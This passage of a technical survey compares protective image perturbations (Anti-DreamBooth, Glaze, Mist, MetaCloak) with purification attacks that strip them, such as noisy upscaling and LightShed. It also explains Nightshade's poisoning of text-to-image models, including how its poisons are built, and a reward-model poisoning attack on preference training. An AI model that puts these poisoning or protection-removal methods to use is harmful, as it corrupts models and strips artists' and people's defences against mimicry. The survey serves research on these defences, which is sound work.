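| 0.15 | 25.97 dB | 0.50 | 80% | 0.15 | 86% | 0.25 |

On VGGFace2 the failure rate rises fastest between 0.01 and 0.03, by 18 points for every 0.01 of budget. The increase slows to about 10 points per 0.01 in the next interval, then to less than 3, then to less than 1. The linear example predicts roughly this curve. A prompt that the faker didn't train on, "a dslr portrait of sks person", gave higher failure rates but a curve of the same shape.

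Each step up the curve also makes the photos look worse:

| Increase in budget | Added failures, VGGFace2 | PSNR lost | LPIPS added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 36 points | 10.3 dB | 0.11 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 19 points | 3.9 dB | 0.09 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 13 points | 5.8 dB | 0.19 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 4 points | 2.8 dB | 0.10 |

For each point added to the failure rate, LPIPS rises about eight times as much in the last budget increase as in the first. PSNR, however, falls least per added point between budgets of 0.03 and 0.05.

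Where the threshold lies depends on what counts as success. BRISQUE, an automatic score that rises as image quality falls, jumped from 15.6 to 33.0 at a budget of 0.01 and barely moved after that. By this measure, the smallest budget spoiled the pictures, though the faces remained. Identity match was still falling at 0.15. Van Le and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge six generated images per person at the default budget. The number of good-quality images fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16, or about one in five.

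The noise at the default budget is also more visible than the paper's word "imperceptible" suggests. Its LPIPS of 0.21 is close to the 0.2 that Glaze's developers called clearly visible, and even a noise budget of 0.03 produces an LPIPS above the limit that most artists accepted for Glaze. The comparison is rough because LPIPS scores vary with the network that computes them and the type of image.

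CelebA-HQ needs a larger budget than the other set of faces, though the model and method were the same. At 0.03 the protection hardly affected face detection, and most of the effect appeared between 0.05 and 0.10. Van Le and colleagues suggest that CelebA-HQ portraits are more alike in pose and quality, which weakens the combined effect of the noise. The default budget is near the bottom of the range where protection rises fastest for CelebA-HQ, but near the top of the corresponding range for the other set, so no single budget can be called sufficient for this method.

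The simple approximation with a fixed surrogate gave nearly the same curve on VGGFace2, with failure rates of 9%, 45%, 56%, 70% and 77% at the five budgets. Changing what the noise is optimised to do can matter far more. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compared two objectives that push the model's prediction error towards the error it makes on a fixed target image. One minimises the squared distance between the two errors, while the other rewards any growth of the prediction error in the target's direction.

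The score combines face detection and identity match, and a lower score means better protection. Unprotected faces scored 0.406. At a stated budget of 8/255, the first objective scored 0.457, which is no protection, and the second scored 0.134. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered the first objective's score only to 0.316. In this test, changing the objective improved protection much more than doubling the budget did.

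### What a budget of 0.05 means

Van Le and colleagues give their budgets as decimals without units, so the size of the change depends on how the program stores pixel values. If the program rescales the usual 0 to 255 range to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 12.75 steps on the original scale. If it rescales to run from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, the same budget allows 6.4 steps.

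The PSNR figures point to the second reading. They can be turned back into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value and compared with the two possible caps, all in steps out of 255:

| Budget as published | Cap on a −1 to 1 scale | Cap on a 0 to 1 scale | Typical change implied by PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
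| 0.10 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.15 | 19.1 | 38.3 | 12.8 |

Projected gradient descent tends to push many pixel values to the limit, so the typical change should be a large part of the cap. It is 67% to 80% of the cap if the budget is on a −1 to 1 scale, but only 34% to 40% if it is on a 0 to 1 scale. This suggests the −1 to 1 scale but doesn't prove it, because a program can use less than its budget. The released code is more direct evidence, since it rescales images to run from −1 to 1 and clips the noise on that scale. Assuming that this code produced the published tables, the default budget is about 6.4/255, and the steep part of the VGGFace2 results lies between 1.3/255 and 3.8/255.

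In an independent run, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025, *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*) applied ASPL to VGGFace2 at 4/255 and measured a PSNR of 38.41 dB and an LPIPS of 0.121, almost exactly the figures in the 0.03 row. Their 4/255 must mean four steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, because a cap of two steps would keep PSNR above 42 dB.

A budget written as a fraction of 255 is still ambiguous unless the pixel scale is given. Park and colleagues ran Anti-DreamBooth at a stated 12/255 and report a PSNR of 34.83 dB, while Van Le and colleagues got 28.77 dB at a stated 12.8/255. Halving every pixel change would produce this 6 dB difference in PSNR, so Park and colleagues probably used a −1 to 1 scale, on which 12/255 allows a change of six levels on the 0–255 scale. If so, their budget is one and a half times that of Ye and colleagues, rather than three times as the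 stated values suggest.

Other papers repeat such numbers. *Anti-Diffusion* (2025) keeps 0.05 as its default, and a table of settings in *Perturbing Attention Gives You More Bang for the Buck* (2024) lists Anti-DreamBooth's 0.05 beside 32/255 for another tool, Mist, without giving a pixel scale for either. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* adapted the Anti-DreamBooth code with a budget of 8/255, which would be four actual pixel steps if the adaptation kept the original scale. Misreading the scale can put a budget off by a factor of two, as large as the gap between 8/255 and 16/255, so a ranking of attacks by published ε can easily be wrong.

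### Training on another version of Stable Diffusion

Van Le and colleagues kept the budget at 0.05 when the person making the fakes used a different version of Stable Diffusion from the one used to craft the perturbations. They also tried an ensemble of three surrogate models, using one at a time in rotation to save memory.

| Crafted on | Faker trains | No face found, VGGFace2 | Identity match, VGGFace2 | No face found, CelebA-HQ | Identity match, CelebA-HQ |
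|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.31 | 37% | 0.48 |
| 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 | 2.1 | 70% | 0.27 | 39% | 0.46 |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 70% | 0.27 | 40% | 0.46 |
| 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 | 2.0 | 79% | 0.24 | 56% | 0.43 |

Crafting the noise on version 1.4 instead of 2.1 barely weakened the attack. Using the ensemble raised the failure rate by 2 to 16 points without increasing the noise budget. Only version 2.0 was outside the ensemble, and without a run crafted on 2.0 itself, the effect of that mismatch is unknown. The ensemble's advantage may also be unreliable, because in a later comparison in *MetaCloak* (2024), the scores of the ensemble and single-model attacks differed by far less than their standard deviations.

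Changing the made-up name had a larger effect than changing the model. When the faker used "t@t" instead of "sks", the detector failed to find a face in only 34% of the VGGFace2 images, although identity match stayed low at 0.30.

These versions of Stable Diffusion differ in their text encoders and in how their generators were trained, but they share an image encoder, and much of the attack seems to work through it. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) modified ASPL to alter the encoder's output directly instead of the pixels. The attack became much weaker because it could no longer exploit the encoder. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that a newer tool also lost little effectiveness when its developers moved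 it among versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1.

Anti-DreamBooth noise is harder to transfer to a model that differs more from the one used to craft it. Park and colleagues crafted the noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained three models on the protected photos. The noise lowered their combined score by 24% on version 1.5 and by 26% on version 2.1. On SDXL, a larger successor with a different image encoder, the score was slightly higher than for unprotected photos, at 0.693 against 0.662. SDXL also has new text encoders and a new generator, so the image encoder may not account for all of the lost protection. Park and colleagues' own method lowered the SDXL score to 0.461 at the same nominal budget, so protecting photos against SDXL didn't strictly require a larger budget.

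Van Le and colleagues also tested Anti-DreamBooth on Astria, a commercial service, using two of its model settings, one of them Stable Diffusion 1.5. They show degraded images of two people but report no scores.

### Blur, JPEG compression and leaked clean photos

Preprocessing did far more damage than a change of version. The budget in these VGGFace2 tests was again 0.05:

| What the faker does to the photos | No face found | Identity match |
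|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 0.33 |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 3 | 48% | 0.42 |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 5 | 19% | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 9 | 7% | 0.59 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 19% | 0.49 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 11% | 0.56 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 8% | 0.59 |
| Nothing, and the photos are unprotected | 7% | 0.63 |

Van Le and colleagues write that blur and compression "slightly" weaken the defence. In their face-detection results, however, mild JPEG compression removed 44 of the 56 points that the protection had added. They base their more favourable judgement on BRISQUE, which stayed high for this prompt. But the preprocessing itself may have spoiled the images, as in the Glaze tests, and they did not test unprotected photos treated the same way. With the other prompt, JPEG at quality 30 gave a BRISQUE score of 8.7, slightly better than the 9.6 for unprotected photos, so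 no damage to quality remained.

ASPL crafts its noise on uncompressed photos and does nothing to help it survive compression. Van Le and colleagues tried neither a larger budget in these tests nor the *Witches' Brew* remedy of simulating the victim's processing during crafting. The budget sweep allows only a rough estimate of the loss. Without compression, a failure rate of 19% would correspond to a budget between 0.01 and 0.03, so JPEG at quality 70 left the noise about as effective as uncompressed noise a fifth to three fifths its size. Raising the budget by the same factor would not necessarily restore the protection, because larger changes survive JPEG's rounding differently.

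The protection also depends on the faker having no clean photos. The failure rate on VGGFace2 fell from 63% to 50% when one of the four photos was clean, to 29% with two, and to 8% with three, almost the same as with no protection. Glaze held up much better when only a quarter of the training pictures were altered, but artists were judging style in that test, so the two scores aren't comparable. Van Le and colleagues didn't test whether stronger noise on the remaining photos could make up for the clean ones.

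## Independent tests of protective perturbations after preprocessing

The developers of Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth chose the preprocessing for their own robustness tests, and a forger has no reason to choose the same. Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who built neither tool, ran a broader test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024, revised 2025). They also tested Mist, another free tool for artists, which uses feature collision with one fixed, unrelated picture as the target.

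Hönig and colleagues ran Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at a budget of 8/255, the figure Mist's developers had used. For Anti-DreamBooth this may mean only four pixel steps, because of the scale its code uses. They couldn't match Glaze to that budget because its soft LPIPS limit doesn't cap the change to any single pixel. Glaze is also closed-source, with three intensity settings, and its developers declined to share code that would have given finer control. Hönig and colleagues therefore used version 1.1.1 at its strongest setting, High.

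The test covered five historical artists, such as Edvard Munch, and five contemporary ones whose styles Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not already imitate. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned that model on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a shoe". Crowd workers compared each image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They chose the image with better quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, giving 500 votes per question for each combination of protection and preprocessing.

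The forger's success rate is the share of votes that went to the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked. Unlike the Glaze developers' score, this rate doesn't make the protection look effective when the model would have imitated the artist badly anyway.

### Four ways to remove a small change

The simplest method, Gaussian noising, adds random noise to the protected pictures before training. The noise partly masks the perturbation but doesn't remove it.

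DiffPure adds noise and then has a diffusion model take it out again. With x for the artwork, δ for the perturbation and z for random noise, the noisy picture is

√α × (x + δ) + √(1 − α) × z,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the protected picture remains. The model then estimates what a clean picture would look like. It learned from ordinary pictures, which rarely contain patterns like δ, so once the noise has drowned δ the model fills in ordinary detail instead. A lower α removes more of the perturbation, but more of the brushwork too.

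Noisy upscaling works similarly, but its second step uses an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and invents the missing detail. Glaze's developers had tried upscaling together with JPEG compression and found that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues found that upscaling magnifies JPEG's artefacts, and that upscaling alone leaves most of the perturbation in place. But the upscaler's developers had trained it on pictures with added noise, so it is good at removing noise, and it removes the perturbation along with the noise.

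The last method, IMPRESS++, extends IMPRESS. It finds a small correction that lets a protected picture pass through the model's encoder and decoder without changing much, then steers generation away from the look of protected pictures and denoises the result. It requires access to the model's internals, whereas someone using the other three methods only needs to be able to upload training images.

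In the linear example, this preprocessing corresponds to a lower k, the fraction of the attacker's shift that survives. A larger ε could in principle compensate, because the forger would need heavier noise to mask the perturbation and would lose more of the artwork. The user study didn't test this, since it used only one budget per tool.

### What the raters preferred

Each cell gives the forger's success rate for quality, then for style:

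| Preprocessing | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% / 21.8% | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% |
| Gaussian noising | 20.6% / 31.2% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 26.6% / 31.0% | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2% / 28.6% | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0% / 44.0% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% |
| Best of the four for each image | 56.6% / 52.4% | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

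Noisy upscaling removed most of the protection from all three tools. The bottom row somewhat overstates the forger's success because it compares the best of four attempts with a single image from unprotected art. But a real forger can also make several attempts and keep the best, so the comparison represents the threat fairly.

Success rates varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling had a quality success rate of 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for both Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. Fame made little difference overall. Across the three tools, the method succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Glaze's developers had argued that IMPRESS worked mainly on famous artists whose styles the model had already learned, but that objection doesn't apply to noisy upscaling.

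### A different training script weakened Glaze

In an independent test, Glaze was much less effective even without preprocessing. In its developers' study, mimicry from protected art succeeded in about 6% of cases and mimicry from unprotected art failed in about 4%. Hönig and colleagues reason that raters should prefer the image from protected art at most 10% of the time. In their study, raters preferred it 22.2% of the time for quality and 30.8% for style. Some of the gap may arise because Hönig and colleagues asked crowd workers instead of artists. However, they also trained on the same glazed pictures with both teams' scripts, and the protection visibly held with the Glaze team's script but weakened with their own.

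The independent testers used a standard public script, which they had not designed to defeat Glaze. It differs from the Glaze team's script in software library, settings and model version. The Glaze team's script used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. Those versions share an image encoder, so an encoder mismatch can't explain the loss of protection. The Glaze team's script also produced worse imitations of unprotected art, and a weak imitation may be easier to spoil. A perturbation budget that is large enough for one training script can therefore be too small for another, even when the attacker has the right encoder.

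### Who moves first

Hönig and colleagues argue that these failures occur because an artist has to choose the perturbation before posting a picture. A forger who downloads it can then try one method after another, including methods invented after the picture was posted. If the artist later uploads a better-protected version, the old one may survive in an archive. The researchers' strongest methods relied on tools that were older than the protections.

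The Glaze Project tested noisy upscaling itself and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. Its main objection was that the method removes details of the style the forger wants to copy, along with the perturbation. The team compares the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill the holes. It says flat, smooth art is the most vulnerable, while faces, textured art and high-contrast art lose more quality.

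Hönig and colleagues checked whether noisy upscaling damages artworks by asking people to compare originals with upscaled copies. Participants preferred the copy 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. This makes serious general damage unlikely, but the check covered only two works by each of six artists, so it could have missed damage to particular kinds of art. The Glaze team later said that Hönig and colleagues' code gave better images than the re-implementation it had used in its first tests.

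The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that it can give artists a false sense of security and lead them to post work they would otherwise have withheld. The Glaze Project replies that virus scanners and spam filters are useful without being future-proof, and that artists will update their tools and glaze their pictures again. That is a reasonable defence of using Glaze on new work, but glazing a picture again doesn't protect copies that forgers already have. The Glaze Project acknowledges on its website that a future algorithm could expose art that is protected today.

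Glaze and Mist were both updated after the user study. Hönig and colleagues tried the new versions, Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, on the work of one cartoon-style artist and judged the results by eye. Both versions made more visible changes than their predecessors, yet noisy upscaling still removed them, and the imitations were nearly as good as before. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that larger changes don't defeat noisy upscaling. The evidence is limited, though, because the test covered only one artist, did not measure budgets, and used a flat style of the kind that the Glaze team considers most vulnerable.

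In response to noisy upscaling, the Glaze team released version 2.1 with what it called short-term tweaks. The team reports stronger protection that varies by style, but it provides sample images rather than success rates. Hönig and colleagues point out that version 2.1 can't protect pictures that artists already posted using earlier versions, and that forgers can adapt to it too.

### MetaCloak: a better objective and a larger budget compared

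None of the three tools simulated the forger's preprocessing while computing the perturbation. *MetaCloak*, by Yixin Liu, Chenrui Fan and colleagues, adds this step to portrait protection. It keeps Anti-DreamBooth's alternating loop but uses five surrogates at different stages of training, so that the perturbation doesn't fit only one. It also blurs, flips or crops the photos at random while computing the perturbation, a technique that had worked for classifiers in *Witches' Brew*.

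The default budget is 11/255, or 0.043. This is above the 8/255 used in the Mist tests and, if both programs use the same pixel scale, slightly below Anti-DreamBooth's published 0.05. Liu and colleagues compare methods at 11/255, so the differences between the methods come from how each one uses the budget.

In the tests with preprocessing, the faker blurred the photos with a filter of kernel size 7, flipped half of them, cropped them to the centre and resized them. The score is a face detector's average confidence that the generated image contains a face, and lower means better protection:

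| Method at 11/255 | VGGFace2, no preprocessing | VGGFace2, preprocessing | CelebA-HQ, no preprocessing | CelebA-HQ, preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (ASPL) | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| ASPL with several surrogates | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MetaCloak | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

On VGGFace2, preprocessing removed nearly all of ASPL's effect on face detection but only a modest part of MetaCloak's. On CelebA-HQ, ASPL had almost no effect even without preprocessing, so there was little to remove. The CelebA-HQ scores for unprotected photos are identical with and without preprocessing on every measure the paper reports, which suggests that the researchers reused one run for both settings.

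MetaCloak's main advantage is that its protection survives preprocessing. Without preprocessing on VGGFace2, ASPL was better at preventing the generated faces from matching the real person (an identity score of −0.34, compared with −0.05 for MetaCloak), although the paper's text claims the opposite.

Liu and colleagues also tested the two additions separately and together, using VGGFace2 photos and the same preprocessing and budget ε. With neither addition, the face score was 0.88. Adding the pool of surrogates lowered it to 0.79, adding simulated preprocessing lowered it to 0.52, and adding both lowered it to 0.43. Simulating the preprocessing therefore accounts for most of the drop.

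They then varied the budget under the same preprocessing, which makes this one of the few experiments that can show what a larger ε buys once the images have been blurred and cropped:

| MetaCloak's budget | Face score | Identity match |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 4/255 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 8/255 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 11/255 (from the main comparison) | 0.43 | −0.15 |
| 16/255 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
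| 32/255 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

A larger budget strengthened the protection. Preprocessed photos at 32/255 protected against face generation better than unprocessed photos at 11/255. At 32/255, however, noise patterns can overwhelm the photo's content, according to Liu and colleagues. Identity match stopped improving steadily beyond 11/255, though its values vary so widely that small differences mean little.

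Improving the objective helped more than any budget increase an attacker could sensibly have made. MetaCloak at 8/255 gave a face score of 0.62 after preprocessing, well below ASPL's 0.88 at 11/255. Liu and colleagues also report that MetaCloak, with a smaller budget, matched the best earlier method at 32/255. MetaCloak's robustness to blurring and cropping therefore came mostly from its objective. Raising the budget also increased robustness, but it made the perturbation more visible.

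This robustness was much weaker against processing that the researchers had not simulated. When they shrank the photos to a quarter of their size, rebuilt them with a super-resolution network, and then applied the usual blur and crops, the face score rose from 0.43 to 0.82, close to the 0.90 for clean photos. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it to 0.62. In a separate run, DiffPure raised it from 0.40 to 0.74 and IMPRESS to 0.54. The budget sweep included none of these methods, so it doesn't show whether 16/255 or 32/255 would have withstood super-resolution.

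MetaCloak also did not solve the problem of old, unprotected photos. In a test without preprocessing, the face score was 0.07 when all four training photos carried the perturbation and 0.79 when one was clean. For someone who already has portraits online, one clean training photo matters more than any budget increase in the sweep.

### Removal by learned patterns and general image models

Noisy upscaling disrupts a perturbation without identifying it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to recognise the difference between clean and protected images. A forger can produce as many training pairs as needed by running a public protection tool on their own pictures.

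*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a program that detects protective perturbations and subtracts them from pictures. Its neural network learns to suppress a picture's content and output only the perturbation. The program then measures the entropy of that output, roughly the amount of information in it. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected and subtracts the output from it. This works because protection tools leave regular patterns that vary less than the pictures themselves.

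Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of images altered by Nightshade, a poisoning tool from Glaze's developers, with no false positives on clean images. They also report removing the perturbations of both Nightshade and Glaze. Raising ε may be a poor defense against such attacks, because a stronger version of the same pattern should be easier to detect. Making the pattern less predictable seems more promising, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explores designs with higher entropy.

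By 2026, forgers no longer needed a specialised tool to remove protective perturbations. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected images to general image models with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". One test used 19 Mist-protected images in the style of Van Gogh. When the forger trained on the protected images directly, CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style among its top three predictions for 1.3% of the imitations. This rose to 74.6% when the open model FLUX cleaned the images first, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, a specialised attack.

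Those images seem to have carried a larger perturbation than the ones in Hönig and colleagues' study. Their average PSNR was 25.9 dB, below the 30.1 dB floor for a budget of 8/255. Unless resizing or recompression lowered that figure, some pixel values must have changed by at least 13 steps. If so, the protection failed in this case even with a budget above 8/255. The cleaned images were even further from the originals, at 19.6 dB, which supports the Glaze team's point that such methods repaint the picture. CLIP scores suggest that the cleaned images could still be used to imitate the painter's style, but CLIP is an unreliable measure of style, and the model had already learned this painter's work.

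Pleimling and colleagues also ran a small user study on Mist-protected cat photos and concluded that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively. Raters preferred images from clean photos to images from LightShed's output in more than 85% of pairs. However, they didn't rate the quality of images from untreated Mist photos significantly worse than that of images from clean ones. LightShed may therefore have done poorly because it damaged the photos, not because the perturbation survived.

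### Attempts to survive purification at a fixed budget

Developers of newer protections have mostly responded by changing how they compute the perturbation. Park and colleagues trained a network to generate perturbations, applying random purification during training so that the perturbations would survive light processing. Yang and colleagues designed their protection to resist purification by diffusion models and compared it with earlier methods at the same budget of 16/255 on a −1 to 1 scale, which equals eight steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that a perturbation of at most 10/255 kept disrupting personalised models until DiffPure ran for more than 150 steps.

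A larger budget still helps these designers, but it also makes the perturbation more visible. *RotGuard* (2026), a face-protection tool, compared budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 with all other settings fixed. The smallest limited how much the perturbation could disrupt a person's identity, and the largest risked visible distortion, so *RotGuard* uses 8/255.

Designing a perturbation to withstand a specific removal method doesn't always work either. Pleimling and colleagues added their own denoiser to the optimisation loop of UnGANable, a tool that protects faces from manipulation by an older type of image generator. They tested this on 17 images from which the denoiser had already removed the protection, and it still removed the protection from 83% of the new versions. The optimisation stalled after a few steps, apparently because the denoiser kept undoing its progress.

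They suggest placing perturbations in an image's low frequencies, the broad, smooth variations that a denoiser has to preserve. As with JPEG compression, this makes the change more visible at the same ε. The evidence for the idea comes from VINE, a watermarking method, but cropping just 0.7% of an image destroyed VINE's watermark.

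## Nightshade: one perceptual budget, four text-to-image models

Glaze's developers at the University of Chicago published a second poisoning method, Nightshade, in 2023. Nightshade is meant to deter companies from training on artists' work without permission by damaging the model itself, whereas Glaze protects one artist's style. If enough poisoned pictures of dogs enter the training set, the model may draw a cat whenever a user asks for a dog.

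Nightshade needs few poisoned samples because it targets one concept at a time. A text-to-image model may train on billions of images, but usually only thousands of them illustrate any one concept. The effect of poisoned dog pictures depends mainly on how many ordinary dog pictures are in the training data, so poisoned images that make up a tiny fraction of the whole dataset can still be a substantial fraction of the dog pictures.

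### How Nightshade builds a poison

The attacker starts with a collection of ordinary captioned images and a public text-to-image model. To turn dogs into cats, the attacker:

1. Uses the model's text encoder to find the captions closest in meaning to "dog", and picks some of them at random.
2. Generates cat pictures with the prompt "a photo of a cat". These are the anchor images.
3. Takes the natural photograph that belongs to each chosen caption and changes it slightly, so that the image encoder gives it nearly the same features as one of the anchors.

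The photograph still shows a dog and its caption still describes a dog, so this is a clean-label poison. With x_t for the photograph, x_a for the anchor, δ for the change, F for the image encoder and p for the perturbation budget, the third step solves

minimise ‖F(x_t + δ) − F(x_a)‖₂² + α × max(LPIPS(x_t + δ, x_t) − p, 0).

Nightshade's objective is the same as Glaze's, including the soft budget, except for the target image. Nightshade can't limit its perturbation to style, as Glaze does, because it has to make the object look like something else to the model.

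### An LPIPS budget of 0.07

Nightshade sets the perceptual budget p to 0.07 in all its experiments. Neither the paper nor its appendix varies p, so the attack's strength at smaller budgets is unreported.

A budget of 0.07 is slightly above the 0.05 that most surveyed artists accepted for Glaze and well below the 0.2 that Glaze's developers called clearly visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* gives a sense of how large a 0.07 budget is.

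In that 2026 paper, an attack capped at 8/255 produced an average LPIPS distance of 0.067. A harmless two-pixel crop and resize produced a distance of 0.074, and re-saving the image as a nearly lossless JPEG produced 0.006. The attack's changes were small, but they were visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

Users of the released program can choose the intensity. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, a higher intensity makes the poison stronger and generally more visible, but the guide gives no success rates for the settings. A longer rendering time also strengthens the poison at a given intensity, much as extra optimisation steps did in *Witches' Brew*.

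The guide advises artists not to label their pictures as nightshaded, because model trainers would then filter them out. Visible changes from Glaze mainly reduce picture quality, but those from Nightshade can also reveal that the picture is poisoned.

### Why about 100 samples were enough

The baseline for Nightshade was a mismatched-caption attack, which pairs unaltered photographs of cats with captions about dogs. This attack needs no perturbation, but it took 500 to 1,000 samples to corrupt a concept, compared with about 100 for Nightshade.

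Nightshade's lower sample count has to come from its choice of captions and anchor images. The perturbation conceals the attack but can't explain the reduction. An unaltered photograph of a cat already has a cat's features, while a perturbed photograph of a dog only approximates them, so the baseline's images were, if anything, stronger.

Each training sample shifts the model's weights in some direction, and a small set of poisons works best when those shifts align. A caption close in meaning to "dog" concentrates its effect on that one idea, while a caption such as "a man walks his dog past a bakery at dusk" spreads it over several. Similarly, randomly chosen cat photographs might include a kitten in a basket and a distant silhouette on a roof, and their effects partly cancel. Pictures generated from "a photo of a cat" tend to show clear, typical cats, so they shift the weights in the same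 direction.

The released program follows the same principle. The artist supplies a single word for the main object, and the University of Chicago recommends in its guide that the picture's caption or alt-text include that word. According to the guide, the attack is strongest when every picture of a concept is shifted towards the same other concept, for example when all cars come to resemble cows.

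The direction of the perturbation matters too. When the developers used Glaze's perturbation instead, the attack needed 800 samples, about eight times as many. Glaze is designed to leave the subject of a picture unchanged, so little of its perturbation would help to turn a dog into a cat. These comparisons change several things at once, so they don't measure the separate effects of the captions, the anchors and the perturbation.

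### Transfer between four models

The developers tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one, LD-CC, from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three were public models: Stable Diffusion 2 (SD-V2), its larger successor SD-XL, and DeepFloyd, which is from a different family. The developers trained these three further on 100,000 images.

They crafted poisons on each model and used them against all four, with 200 poisons and the same LPIPS budget every time. A CLIP classifier judged the generated pictures:

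| Poisons crafted on | Victim: LD-CC | Victim: SD-V2 | Victim: SD-XL | Victim: DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| SD-V2 | 87% | 87% | 81% | 86% |
| SD-XL | 90% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The attack's success rate was 87% to 96% when the attacker had the victim's model and 72% to 90% when the attacker had a different one. Using a different model therefore lowered the success rate but did not require larger perturbations.

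The drop in attack success depended heavily on the surrogate. Poisons crafted on LD-CC averaged 76% success against the other three models, while those crafted on SD-XL averaged 89%. Against SD-V2, the SD-XL poisons did slightly better than poisons crafted on SD-V2 itself (90% versus 87%). An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can recover most of the lost success by choosing a good surrogate, without increasing the perturbation budget.

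Nightshade's developers suggest that SD-XL is a better model that extracts more general image features, so a perturbation that changes them is more likely to affect other models. The results fit that explanation but don't test it, because the four models differ in training data, size and design as well as quality. Encoder similarity may also contribute. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that SD-XL's image encoder has largely the same structure as the earlier Stable Diffusion encoder, though its developers trained it with larger batches on internal data.

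Poisons crafted on the other three models succeeded against DeepFloyd 79% to 88% of the time. A shared type of encoder can't explain this, because DeepFloyd generates pixels directly instead of working on the compressed features that Stable Diffusion uses.

The transfer test may understate how much attack success drops when the attacker's model differs from the target, because it used 200 poison samples. Nightshade needs only about 100 when the models match, so a somewhat weaker poison can still succeed with 200. The gap between matching and different models might be wider at 50 or 100 samples, but the transfer table covers only 200.

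### Why a caption filter missed the poisons

Developers often clean web data by scoring how well each caption fits its image with an alignment model such as CLIP, then discarding the pairs with low scores.

Such a filter works well on poisons with mismatched captions. In the Nightshade paper, it caught 89% of them (recall), and 91% of the samples it flagged were poisons (precision). Against Nightshade, recall fell to 47% and precision to 63%, and the filter also discarded 10% of clean images. Removing the flagged samples lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%.

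Even 63% precision overstates the filter's usefulness, because precision depends on how common poisons are in the test. If 200 Nightshade poisons were mixed with 100,000 clean images, the filter would remove 94 poisons and 10,000 clean images at the same detection rates, so fewer than one in a hundred discarded images would be poisoned. The remaining 106 poisons would still be about as many as a Nightshade attack needs.

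The filter fails because Nightshade's perturbation barely changes the features that an alignment model extracts. The developers attribute this to a difference in training. A text-to-image model's encoder learns to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture, while an alignment model learns which captions go with which pictures and can ignore much of that detail. A perturbation aimed at one kind of encoder may do little to the other. The transfer table is therefore limited evidence about vision-language models, many of which use encoders trained for alignment.

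Small changes can still affect alignment encoders. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked these encoders directly, targeting preference training. In this training, people choose the better of two generated images, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the text-to-image model learns to produce images that the reward model scores highly.

In one attack, each poisoned pair contains a good picture of fruit and a worse one. The attacker alters the good picture so that the reward model's frozen encoder gives it the features of strawberries. Annotators prefer that picture for its quality, and the reward model learns to favour strawberries whenever the prompt mentions fruit. With 2% of the pairs poisoned and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a CLIP-based reward model preferred the attacker's concept in 90% to 100% of test pairs, depending on the concept.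 Before poisoning, the range was 26% to 56%.

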